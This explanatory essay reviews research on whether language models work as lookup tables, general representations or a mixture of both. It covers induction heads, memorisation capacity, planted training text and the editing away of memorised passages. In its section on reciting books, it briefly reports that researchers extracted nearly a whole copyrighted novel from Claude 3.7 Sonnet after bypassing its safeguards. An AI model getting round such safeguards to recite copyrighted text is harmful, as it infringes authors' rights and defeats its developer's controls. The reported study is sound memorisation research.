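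The network may find a regularity other than the rule of addition. If it works out only the last digit of each sum, about 20 candidates remain, and the number of bits needed to specify the answer drops from 7.6 to 4.3, even though the network cannot estimate how large the sum is. Surface cues also reduce the number of bits needed. If the option containing "not" is correct in 70% of two-way questions, a model that relies on this cue needs 0.88 bits per question instead of 1.

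Shallow regularities can reduce a network's loss only so far. The last-digit network can't get below 4.3 bits until it learns something about size, so further training pushes it to do so. This is probably the best reason to expect larger models with more training to rely less on crude cues. A general rule would lower the loss, but gradient descent may fail to find it, or may find hundreds of extra narrow rules that lower the loss nearly as much.

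In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang argued for a deflationary view of language models by comparing them to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. He meant that they seem original because they can't reproduce their sources exactly. Yetman replies that compression and representation are compatible, since compression may be how models come to form representations. He is right, but compression doesn't guarantee representation. The JPEG format shrinks photographs of cats and dogs in the same way, partly by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, and no part of a cat photograph's file stands for a cat.

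A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* goes further and claims that a language model is "'just' compression of a lookup table". The reader's reason is that a given input always produces the same output unless someone deliberately adds randomness. By this standard, a pocket calculator and the carrying procedure that children learn are also compressed lookup tables. The description fits all of them, so it can't distinguish retrieval from computation.

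### What the training objective leaves open

Some sceptics infer from the training objective alone that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy", a term that also covers similar inferences from other low-level descriptions. For example, someone might say that a language model can't reason because it only performs statistical calculations or linear algebra. One could equally argue that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

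To infer from a low-level description of a system that it lacks an ability, we need another premise, that nothing fitting the description could have that ability. Dismissing a chatbot as "just autocomplete" without supplying this premise is a fallacy. Bender and Koller's octopus argument may have other problems, but it avoids this fallacy because they do supply the premise, arguing that text alone carries too little signal about what lies outside it.

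Exposing the fallacy removes a bad argument against representations but doesn't show that networks have them. Millière and Buckner accept this, and propose treating the idea that a language model is a Blockhead as a null hypothesis, a default that evidence has to overturn. Psychologists who study animals treat explanations based on reflexes and simple conditioning the same way. Millière and Buckner argue that a model's architecture, training objective, size and training data often don't settle what it can do, so researchers also have to study its behaviour and what happens inside it.

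Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that representing the world could be a means to predicting text. Some internal understanding of physics, for example, would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. They connect this to teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the content of an internal state depends on its function, meaning what natural selection favoured it for doing. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and selection favoured those states because they helped toads catch flies. Similarly, gradient descent keeps weights that reduce prediction error. If tracking forces reduces that error, a state that tracks them has the function of doing so.

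The toad example also shows a difficulty with this reply. The toad would enter the same state in response to a small dark pellet, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that state represents flies or merely small, dark, moving things. Likewise, a state in a language model might track forces or how people write about forces, and either would reduce the model's prediction error on a physics textbook.

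Goldstein and Levinstein give two further replies to the "stochastic parrots" argument that don't depend on looking inside a model. The first is that people also learn a great deal from statistical patterns, so learning from patterns can't rule out understanding. That seems right, but it leaves open what a particular language model has learned. The second is that models have abilities they weren't directly trained for, such as performing a new task after a few examples in the prompt. This is weaker evidence, because a good pattern matcher should be able to continue a pattern set up in the prompt, and Millière and Buckner say that learning from a prompt can itself be seen as pattern completion.

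A text-only model has no contact with cats, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply to Bender and Koller that representation doesn't require direct contact. They borrow the example of a barometer, whose reading represents a storm even though neither causes the other and a fall in air pressure causes both. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes a model's activations, so a causal chain connects cats to the model too.

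They add that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world produces the messages it overhears, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this explicitly, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers only on the output of a hidden process. The networks' activations came to have the geometric arrangement that theory predicts for an ideal observer's beliefs about that process.

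This result counts against Bender and Koller's premise that a learner can't recover a relation from data that show only one side of it. For at least some processes, the visible side contains enough information to do so. The result doesn't show that English text contains enough information about ropes and coconuts, and it doesn't affect their definition of meaning.

### From failed tables to representations

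Yetman argues that if a model answers correctly on inputs that its training data can't have contained, a lookup table doesn't explain its success. He sees no serious explanation other than representations, so he concludes that the model probably uses them.

Part of his evidence is a network that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello, and kept making them in a quarter of the game that the experimenters had withheld from its training. He also describes a 2022 experiment on colour by Patel and Pavlick. They gave GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI model, a prompt with 60 examples that paired colour names with RGB codes. An RGB code gives the amounts of red, green and blue as three numbers, so orange is 255, 165, 0. The examples came from one part of the spectrum and the test colours from another. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. The marking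 was strict enough that "wine" would count as wrong for "dark red".

GPT-3 might have memorised the standard codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space. This gave the colours new codes but preserved the distances and directions between them. The model did just as well, at 36%. When they shuffled the codes at random instead, it scored only 13%.

An exact table can't explain these results. The rotated pairs are unlikely to occur in the training text, so a table should do as badly with them as with the shuffled ones. Simple retrieval from the prompt doesn't work well either, because the nearest of the 60 examples names a colour from the wrong part of the spectrum. The model seems to have used information about how colours relate to one another. Goldstein and Levinstein report that, in the same study, GPT-3 could also label positions to the south and west on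 a grid after examples that used only northerly or easterly positions.

GPT-3 was still wrong about almost two-thirds of the rotated colours, even with three guesses. Yetman calls the representational explanation natural but "not necessarily inevitable", and the experiment doesn't support a much stronger claim. The scores alone can't rule out that a model stored the ordinary codes and adjusted them after working out the rotation from the examples. That would combine retrieval with some representation of the colour space.

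The weakest step in the argument is the claim that there are no other serious contenders. A bag of heuristics can answer questions absent from the training data, because each rule covers many inputs. Yetman himself insists that no behaviour proves that a system has a representation. Maha, for example, could have reached the school without a map by trying every possible route. His definition therefore also requires the internal state to help cause the behaviour.

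More generally, he prefers representations because they unify explanations. In an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. If the squirrel represents the feeder's location and has reaching it as a goal, one explanation covers every case. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would have to change each time. But a single explanation is better only if the squirrel uses much the same process each time. If a network consists of thousands of separate rules, the less unified explanation is correct.

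Yetman also responds to the objection that the lookup-table view is a straw man. He finds some published statements that come close to the view, such as a 2024 claim by Dentella and colleagues that language models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns". He then defends it as a serious possibility by identifying lookup systems with finite-state automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. He argues that anything more powerful needs a memory it can write to and read from, and that such a memory is a clear case of representation. On this argument, language models have representations if they are more powerful than finite-state automata and lack them otherwise.

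This choice seems too restrictive. A laptop has finite memory, so it is strictly a finite-state automaton, but its files and variables are still representations. Whether a system has representations depends on how its states are organised, not on how many it has. But his main conclusion doesn't depend on the automata. He claims only that language models don't always work by table lookup, and accepts that they certainly do sometimes. He also takes no position on whether their representations are about the world or only about features of text.

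Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a memorised fact can be a representation, if a representation only has to carry information. Memorisation counts against representation only if representing something also requires a robust model of it, or the ability to reason about it. Their main evidence that networks go beyond memorising is a small transformer that first memorised sums, then learned a general method and discarded what it had memorised. This shows that gradient descent can find a general procedure, but not how often it does so in a model trained on a broad range of text.

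Inference Magazine uses such findings to test whether a language model is a parrot. If it were, researchers who opened it up would basically find a lookup table, but they find circuits, which the magazine describes as general algorithms for solving classes of problems. The test isn't clear-cut, because part of any transformer looks like a lookup table: researchers can describe its feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values. Finding one general circuit also doesn't tell them how much of the model's behaviour depends on it. The magazine notes that the models failed to generalise in areas where they had seen too few examples.

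Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar concession about the Othello network, one of their best examples of representation. They cite a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues suggesting that the network works out its moves from the board position using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few simple principles. If that is right, the network represents the board internally and uses a bag of heuristics to choose its moves.

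## The case that one network does both, and what each view predicts

If the Othello network tracks the board internally but picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules, neither of the first two views describes it well. A third group of researchers thinks large language models are usually mixed in this way. They think one network contains memorised text, narrow rules and general procedures, and can use several of these on the same question at once.

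### Many mechanisms in parallel

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and tie each to something researchers can look for inside a network.

The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, requires a feature that responds to many different descriptions of one thing. The example given is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can change the output, but a test so far outside the normal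 range is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role.

In state-of-the-world understanding, links between features record facts that happen to be true, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It also includes tracking a changing situation, as the Othello network does with the board. In principled understanding, the highest level, a circuit (a set of components that together carry out one computation) replaces many memorised facts with the rule behind them. The main example is the small transformer that first memorised sums and then learned a general method.

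The higher tiers don't replace the lower ones. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and seldom consult each other. For example, when Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general, including football. Another responds to the name, raises the score of basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The model answers "basketball" because both pathways raise its score.

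Sometimes the less reliable mechanisms determine the output. Researchers have found a circuit in a model that processes the logical form of a syllogism regardless of its content. But the model is still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd content, such as one concluding that some apples are institutions, because other mechanisms respond to the content. Millière and Buckner point out that people's logical judgements are also biased towards believable conclusions.

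We can't tell from a right answer which mechanism produced it, so Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success doesn't justify trusting a language model as much as we would trust a mind that relied on a few unifying principles.

### Understanding as compact description

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar position by treating understanding as a matter of degree. On his account, a system understands a property of a domain if it has an internal model that tracks real patterns there, connects to the domain in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. Like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he calls a pattern real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance.

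By this standard, a network that added with an exact table would have no understanding of addition, and one that used the carrying procedure would have a good deal of understanding. A rule for the last digit alone falls in between. Storing it takes about 330 bits, one digit for each of the 100 pairs of final digits, but it saves about 33,000 bits across the 10,000 answers, so it captures a real pattern.

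A surface cue can pass the same test. A rule that always picks the option containing "not" may capture a real pattern in a test set, but not one in what makes arguments work. Whether a system understands therefore depends on what we take the domain to be and how wide a range of conditions its predictions must hold under. Freeborn's account allows for this, since he reserves a high degree of understanding for systems that predict well across a wide range.

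Freeborn concludes that deep-learning systems often do understand in this sense, but in fragments, a view he calls the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis". Each fragment is reliable locally, but few general principles unify them, and the network's internal variables often don't correspond to the natural variables of the domain. He argues mainly from well-defined domains such as geometry, algebra and games. He separates the question of whether language models understand language from the question of whether that gives them any understanding of the world, which he thinks needs different evidence.

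### Induction heads

A very short procedure can itself consist of matching, so compactness doesn't neatly separate pattern matching from general procedures. The standard example is a transformer circuit called an induction head. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the circuit predicts B.

Elhage and colleagues described the circuit in a two-layer transformer in 2021. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that it also matters in large models. They were trying to explain in-context learning, the tendency of a model's predictions to improve as the text gets longer. They measured it by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. Beckmann and Queloz note that the evidence for large models was mostly behavioural.

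The attention part of each transformer block contains several "heads", each of which moves information between positions in its own way. At the current position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, q. Each position i that it can draw on has a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ. The head scores each position by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding up the products, written q·kᵢ. Leaving aside a scaling factor, it then gives position i the weight

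aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position. If one position out of ten scores 6 and the rest score 0, that position gets about 98% of the weight, so the head copies almost entirely from the best match.

Suppose the text is "carpet seven lamp blue carpet" and each word is one token. The circuit needs two heads, one in an earlier layer than the other:

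1. At "seven", the earlier head attends to the position just before it and records there that "seven" came after "carpet".
2. At the second "carpet", the later head's query matches the key of any position that came after "carpet", so "seven" gets nearly all the weight.
3. The later head copies "seven" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

An induction head is a general procedure for retrieval, so it works even if the words "carpet seven" never occurred in the training data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and the head doesn't need to store any of them. Like a lookup table, it finds a matching entry and returns the item paired with it, but the entries are in the prompt, not in the weights.

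Millière and Buckner use Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that are content-specific and those that are not, which fits this case better than "lookup" versus "general". A content-specific computation depends on the particular input, like a habit of continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Other computations work the same way whatever the content, and an induction head is one of these even though it retrieves.

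Success on a new pair doesn't rule out pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it. Suppose the training data contain repetitions in which "carpet" and "lamp" each appeared as A, with several of the same words as B. A learner can then treat the two as interchangeable, so if it has seen "lamp seven lamp seven", it can complete "carpet seven carpet" with "seven". This substitution doesn't work for a word that never appeared as B in training, so testing with such words is more informative.

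### Rules with variables

An induction head helps only if the current token has appeared before. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a more abstract mechanism in Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each prompt gave two examples of a rule, either ABA or ABB, and an unfinished third example, all in randomly chosen words. For example, after "carpet seven carpet" and "lamp blue lamp", "river coat" should continue with "river". Neither word appeared in the earlier examples, so an ordinary induction head has nothing to match. The model was right 95% of the time.

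Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of heads. Heads in early layers compare the words within each example and mark the third word as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it repeats. Heads in middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next in the unfinished example. Heads in later layers then fetch the word that fills that role, so even this procedure ends in retrieval.

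To test the account, the researchers paired prompts in which the same word played different roles, such as the final "carpet" in "carpet seven carpet" and "seven carpet carpet". Copying the relevant heads' outputs from one prompt into the other shifted the answer towards the one the other rule would give. Disabling the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while disabling the least relevant heads in the same layers did so only once almost all the heads in the model were disabled. The middle group of heads was largely separate from the ordinary induction heads.

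Yang and colleagues say the results are strikingly at odds with calling language models stochastic parrots or approximate retrieval engines. That seems right for this task, at least if "retrieval" means retrieval from the training data. But the task involves only one relation, sameness, and the copying and disabling tests used sets of only 20 prompts. The first two groups of heads also carried some information about the specific words, so their As and Bs weren't perfectly abstract.

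### Which mechanism does what

A sceptic can object that saying a network does both explains nothing, because the claim fits every result and so predicts none. If a model solves a new problem, a defender of the mixed view credits a general procedure, and if it fails, the defender blames retrieval or a narrow rule. The objection is fair against any version of the view that assigns mechanisms after seeing the scores, and the committee comparison is open to it. To answer it, researchers have to identify the mechanisms separately and predict which tasks the model will do worse on when they disable one.

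*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of induction head, which copy earlier text, in four language models with roughly seven or eight billion weights each. Token heads copy the next token, while concept heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens and carry over its meaning. The paper compares this to reading, where psychologists distinguish a route through letters and sounds from a route straight to meaning. For example, one patient with a brain injury read "canary" aloud as "parrot", a word related in meaning but not in spelling or sound.

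They then gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Disabling the concept heads in Llama 2 7B made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect verbatim copying. With the token heads disabled, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy English words after either change, since both kinds of head can copy them. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat.

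The two routes fail on different tasks, which is the kind of answer the sceptic asks for. They were less cleanly separated in Pythia, one of the four models, and for single-token words. Both routes copy from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model relies on memorised training text and how much on general rules.

Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues that addresses that question more directly. The study sorts a model's components by how much a small change to their weights raises the average loss over many inputs. A change that adds 1 to the loss on all of 1,000 inputs raises the average by 1, while a change that adds 1 on a single input raises it by only 0.001. This measure therefore separates components that many inputs use from those that only a few use. Removing the components that few inputs use suppressed the model's ability to recite text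 verbatim and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its ability to reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text.

A complete answer would also predict which mechanism a network will develop. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB task. To test whether a network had learned an abstract rule, they replaced the average activation for one role with that for the other and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the opposite rule would give. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, 5% of answers flipped. With ten rules, 95% flipped, and with two rules and at least 500 words, nearly all did.

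In a more informative test, every word appeared only as an A or only as a B during training, and the roles were then reversed. Models with the 100-word vocabulary failed, while models with larger vocabularies succeeded. Networks without attention showed the same dependence on vocabulary size, so varied data seem to matter more here than the transformer design.

It would follow that a language model relies on word associations for tasks whose training examples use few words and few rules. This prediction rests on small networks and artificial tasks, and it would be hard to measure how varied web text is for a given task.

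### What each view predicts

The table states each view in a fairly pure form, and most researchers would hold weaker versions of the first two. The third view is compatible with more results than the others, so results support it only where its defenders say in advance which mechanism handles which task. In the row on facts, every view predicts that networks store them, because no rule could work out Marie Curie's profession from her name. The views differ on the form in which networks store facts.

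| Matter | Lookup-style pattern matching | General representations | Both in one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The weights hold much of the training data, and performance depends on it. | The weights hold mostly shared rules and features, with few verbatim copies. | The weights hold both, and removing the copies largely spares the rules. |
| Dependence on similar training examples | Accuracy drops as similar examples become rarer. | Once the network has learned a rule, no particular examples matter much. | Dependence is strong for some tasks and weak for others, in line with the mechanism each task uses. |
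| Fact recall | Recall depends on wording close to the training text. | Facts attach to a representation of the subject, so recall survives rewording. | Several routes add up, some through the subject and some through the phrasing. |
| Effects of editing activations | Edits disrupt the answer or swap in another stored one, without a systematic pattern. | Changing one represented property changes every answer that depends on it, as predicted. | Edits work as predicted on some tasks and only partly where another mechanism also supplies the answer. |
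| Arithmetic | Errors cluster on sums unlike those in the training data. | One procedure works for numbers of any length the network can process. | Several partial methods combine, and accuracy fades outside the range they cover. |
| Consistency of world models | The network has no single model of a situation, so its answers about it often conflict. | One internal state obeys the rules of the domain throughout. | The internal state is mostly accurate, with local conflicts, especially in rare situations. |
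| Unfamiliar problems | The network fails when no stored example is similar enough. | The network succeeds wherever a rule it has learned applies, however odd the wording. | The network succeeds if it has a suitable general procedure and other mechanisms don't outvote it. |

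## How much of its training data a network stores

If a network answers by retrieval, its weights must hold what it retrieves. To find out how much they hold, researchers have estimated how much a network can store and checked how much of its training data it can reproduce.

### Random labels and rare animals

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave image classifiers a task with no rule to learn. They took CIFAR-10, a set with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". Standard networks still learned to give the assigned label for every training photograph, but their accuracy on new photographs was no better than chance. The random labels contain 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits, and the networks had more than a million weights, which was ample capacity to store them.

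The same networks classified new photographs well when they trained on the true labels. A network can therefore act as a lookup table when its data contain no rule, but this doesn't show what it does when the data do contain one. Devansh Arpit and colleagues compared the two cases later that year. Networks trained on real data learned some examples early and easily, whereas for networks trained on random data, all examples were about equally hard. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on new images rose at first, then fell as the network began to memorise the false labels. Gradient descent seems to learn shared patterns before individual exceptions.

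Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a learner may have to memorise rare examples to generalise as well as possible. Suppose a training set has 10,000 animal photographs, drawn at random from a population in which 2,000 rare species each account for one photograph in 10,000. About 740 of these species will appear exactly once in the training set, and they will make up over 7% of new photographs. A learner that ignores single examples as possible flukes will get most of that 7% wrong. A learner that stores them will also store some mislabelled photographs, but these do little harm because each affects only new images that closely resemble it.

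Feldman's argument depends on rare cases having little in common with frequent ones. It applies better to species and capital cities than to addition, where a rule learned from common sums also covers rare ones.

In 2018 Satrajit Chatterjee built networks entirely out of lookup tables. Each table in the first layer takes a few binary inputs, such as eight black-or-white pixels. Eight pixels can form 256 patterns, and for each pattern the table stores the most common label among the training images containing it. Tables in each later layer take the outputs of several tables in the layer before. Training involves no gradient descent. The networks did far better than chance on new images, though not as well as standard methods, and they could also memorise random labels.

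Networks of lookup tables can generalise to a new image because it is made of small patterns that occurred in training, even though the whole image did not. Addition with carrying works similarly, using a table of single-digit sums to add longer numbers. A single table of whole inputs has no entry for a new one, so it matters whether a network's tables store whole inputs or fragments, not just whether it contains tables.

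### Bits per weight

To find out how much a language model can store, we need to separate what it has memorised from what it can work out. For example, a model may have seen the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer, but one that could do the multiplication wouldn't need to remember the digits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the separation with a second model, which serves as a reference for what is predictable in general. In simplified form, the number of bits memorised about a passage x is

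m(x) = log₂(max(p, q) / q),

where p is the probability that the tested model gives the passage and q is the probability from the reference model. If the reference model would need 60 bits to encode a passage and the tested model needs 20, the tested model holds about 40 bits about that passage in particular. If both need 20, the passage is simply predictable and m(x) is zero.

One study measured capacity by training transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The transformers had between roughly 100,000 and 20 million weights, and the training sets varied in size. The models memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights could store some 5,100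 strings.

Networks apparently can't use most of the bits in a weight for storage. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. With 16-bit weights, the larger Llama 2 model could store at most half a bit per training token. If its capacity per weight is similar to what Morris and colleagues measured, that limit falls to about an eighth of a bit.

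The limit is much tighter for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits per training token. By Shieber's low estimate of the information in English, each token carries nearly 4 bits, so the model could hold about one part in 2,000 of its training text, even if it stored nothing else.

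This is a long extrapolation. Llama 3 8B is 400 times larger than the largest model in the capacity experiments. Those models also saw each random string at least 250 times, and a large model probably sees most passages far less often. Morris and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings. But even if the true capacity were ten times higher, the model would still have room for only about half a percent of its training text.

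By the same estimate, 3.6 gigabytes could still hold up to 58,000 books of 100,000 words each. The limit rules out storing most of the training data, but a model could have memorized a large library's worth of text word for word.

### When the capacity is full

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, which does contain patterns. As they enlarged the training set, the amount memorised rose until it reached the model's capacity and then fell. Performance on new text got worse as the set approached capacity and improved rapidly once the set exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns. This supports the argument that limited storage favours rules, though the text experiments also used fairly small models.

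They also gave the models the first half of 64-token passages and checked whether the output matched the second half exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every passage. With large sets, they completed training passages hardly more often than unseen passages. Some text is so predictable that a model can reproduce it without having stored it, so an exact match isn't always evidence of memorisation.

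A full network may also neglect rare material instead of finding a rule for it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this in a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. Each task k makes up a fraction πₖ of the training data and needs several features, and λₖⱼ measures how much its feature j contributes. They proved that a network with room for N features does best to keep the N with the highest values of

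uₖⱼ = πₖ λₖⱼ.

For example, suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data, a rare one makes up 5%, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. If a feature's score is its contribution multiplied by its task's share of the data, the first five features of the common task score 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the best feature of the rare task scores 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns only features of the common task, and one with room for five also learns the best feature of the rare task.

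Huang and colleagues trained narrow and wide networks on 32 tasks. The narrow networks partly learned a rare task each time it appeared, then forgot it as training on the common tasks resumed. More training didn't help them. The wide networks remembered what they had learned between appearances and built on it. Huang and colleagues then inserted invented tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

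A larger model may do better on unusual questions because it has room for skills that a smaller model loses, and not necessarily because it has memorised the answers. Extra room also helps a model learn rare rules, so the success of very large models does not by itself show that they store more text.

### Reciting books

The average amount a model stores per text is a poor guide to how much it stores of any particular one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. Every ten characters through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

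The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, so it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would produce the whole continuation 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%.

By this standard, most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. For 43% of the Harry Potter text, the model had at least a one-in-two chance of producing the exact continuation. Given the first few words of the opening chapter, it could reproduce almost the entire book. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta.

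To check that the models weren't just guessing well, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book from the collection. It could continue only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. Good guessing therefore doesn't explain the original results, at least for long stretches of a novel.

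The measured rate depends on the test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B reproduces 7% of passages from *The Great Gatsby* word for word if it always chooses its most probable next token. Counting every passage that the model has a high enough probability of producing gives 21%.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, but their models memorise too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, without the researchers bypassing any safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96% once they had bypassed its safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped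 after the first chapter, at 4%. The settings differed between the chatbots, so they can't be ranked by these figures. Harry Potter was also an extreme case, as most of the experiments on the eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less.

Larger models generally reproduce more of their training text. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) gave 20 open models 32-token passages from their training text and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly. The share of passages they completed exactly rose steadily with size within each family of models, but differed by up to a factor of 100 between families. StarCoder, a family trained on computer code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%. OLMo 3, though more capable than OLMo 2, had a lower rate at the same size. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's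 larger training set.

### Planted text

Many websites quote Harry Potter, which is probably why language models can recite it more easily than *Sandman Slim*, but we can't tell from a finished model how often each passage appeared in its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore trained language models with 1 or 8 billion weights and planted texts in their training data, including passages from books, invented biographies and questions from standard tests. They chose at random how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256, so that they could attribute differences in recall to the number of copies.

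More copies of a planted text led to stronger memorisation, and larger models needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect when the rest of the training text was five times larger. Planted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorised by the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were memorised more than those that appeared throughout. Unlike a lookup table, which keeps an entry until someone deletes it, a network can lose a stored text when later training changes the same weights.

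Partial copies of a passage also help a model memorize it. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theories about language models by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes work by Shilov and colleagues on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from several texts that partly overlap with it. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces recitation, but a passage that occurs only once may still have many near-copies.

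On three of the tests, planting a single copy of a question in the training data was enough to raise a model's accuracy on it. But training on some of the questions mostly didn't improve performance on the others. One test, WinoGrande, uses pairs of fill-in-the-gap sentences that differ by a word or so. For example, one sentence might be "The jar didn't fit on the shelf because the ___ was too tall", where the answer is "jar". In its twin, "tall" becomes "low" and the answer becomes "shelf". Models that had trained on one sentence did worse on its twin than on new sentences.

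We'd expect this mistake from fuzzy retrieval, so it is good evidence that language models sometimes answer that way. But the planted questions were a tiny part of the training data. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of examples is too few for a model to learn the task, so it can only memorise them.

For the biographies, by contrast, models trained on many paraphrases instead of identical copies could still supply details about the person. When the number of copies was high and the prompt gave only the person's name, the larger model did better after paraphrases than after exact repetition, so it had evidently stored something less tied to wording than a string of text.

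### Removing what the network memorised

A model that can recite a book might still use entirely separate weights to reason. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this in the experiment that Beckmann and Queloz cite, deleting the components that few inputs use. They wrote each weight matrix W that they edited as a sum of simple pieces,

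W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ.

The piece uᵢvⱼᵀ responds to one pattern of incoming activations, vⱼ, and adds another pattern, uᵢ, to the output. The researchers scored each piece by λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly vⱼ occurs in ordinary text and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to uᵢ. They kept the highest-scoring pieces that together made up 60% of the total score and deleted the rest.

Merullo and colleagues made this edit in three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used known memorised passages to choose the layers, but the scores themselves didn't depend on any list of passages to forget. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. Prediction of ordinary text got slightly worse, by about a quarter of a bit per token. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

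| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The strong view that a model's performance depends on stored training text doesn't fit the bottom two rows. The mixed view predicts this pattern.

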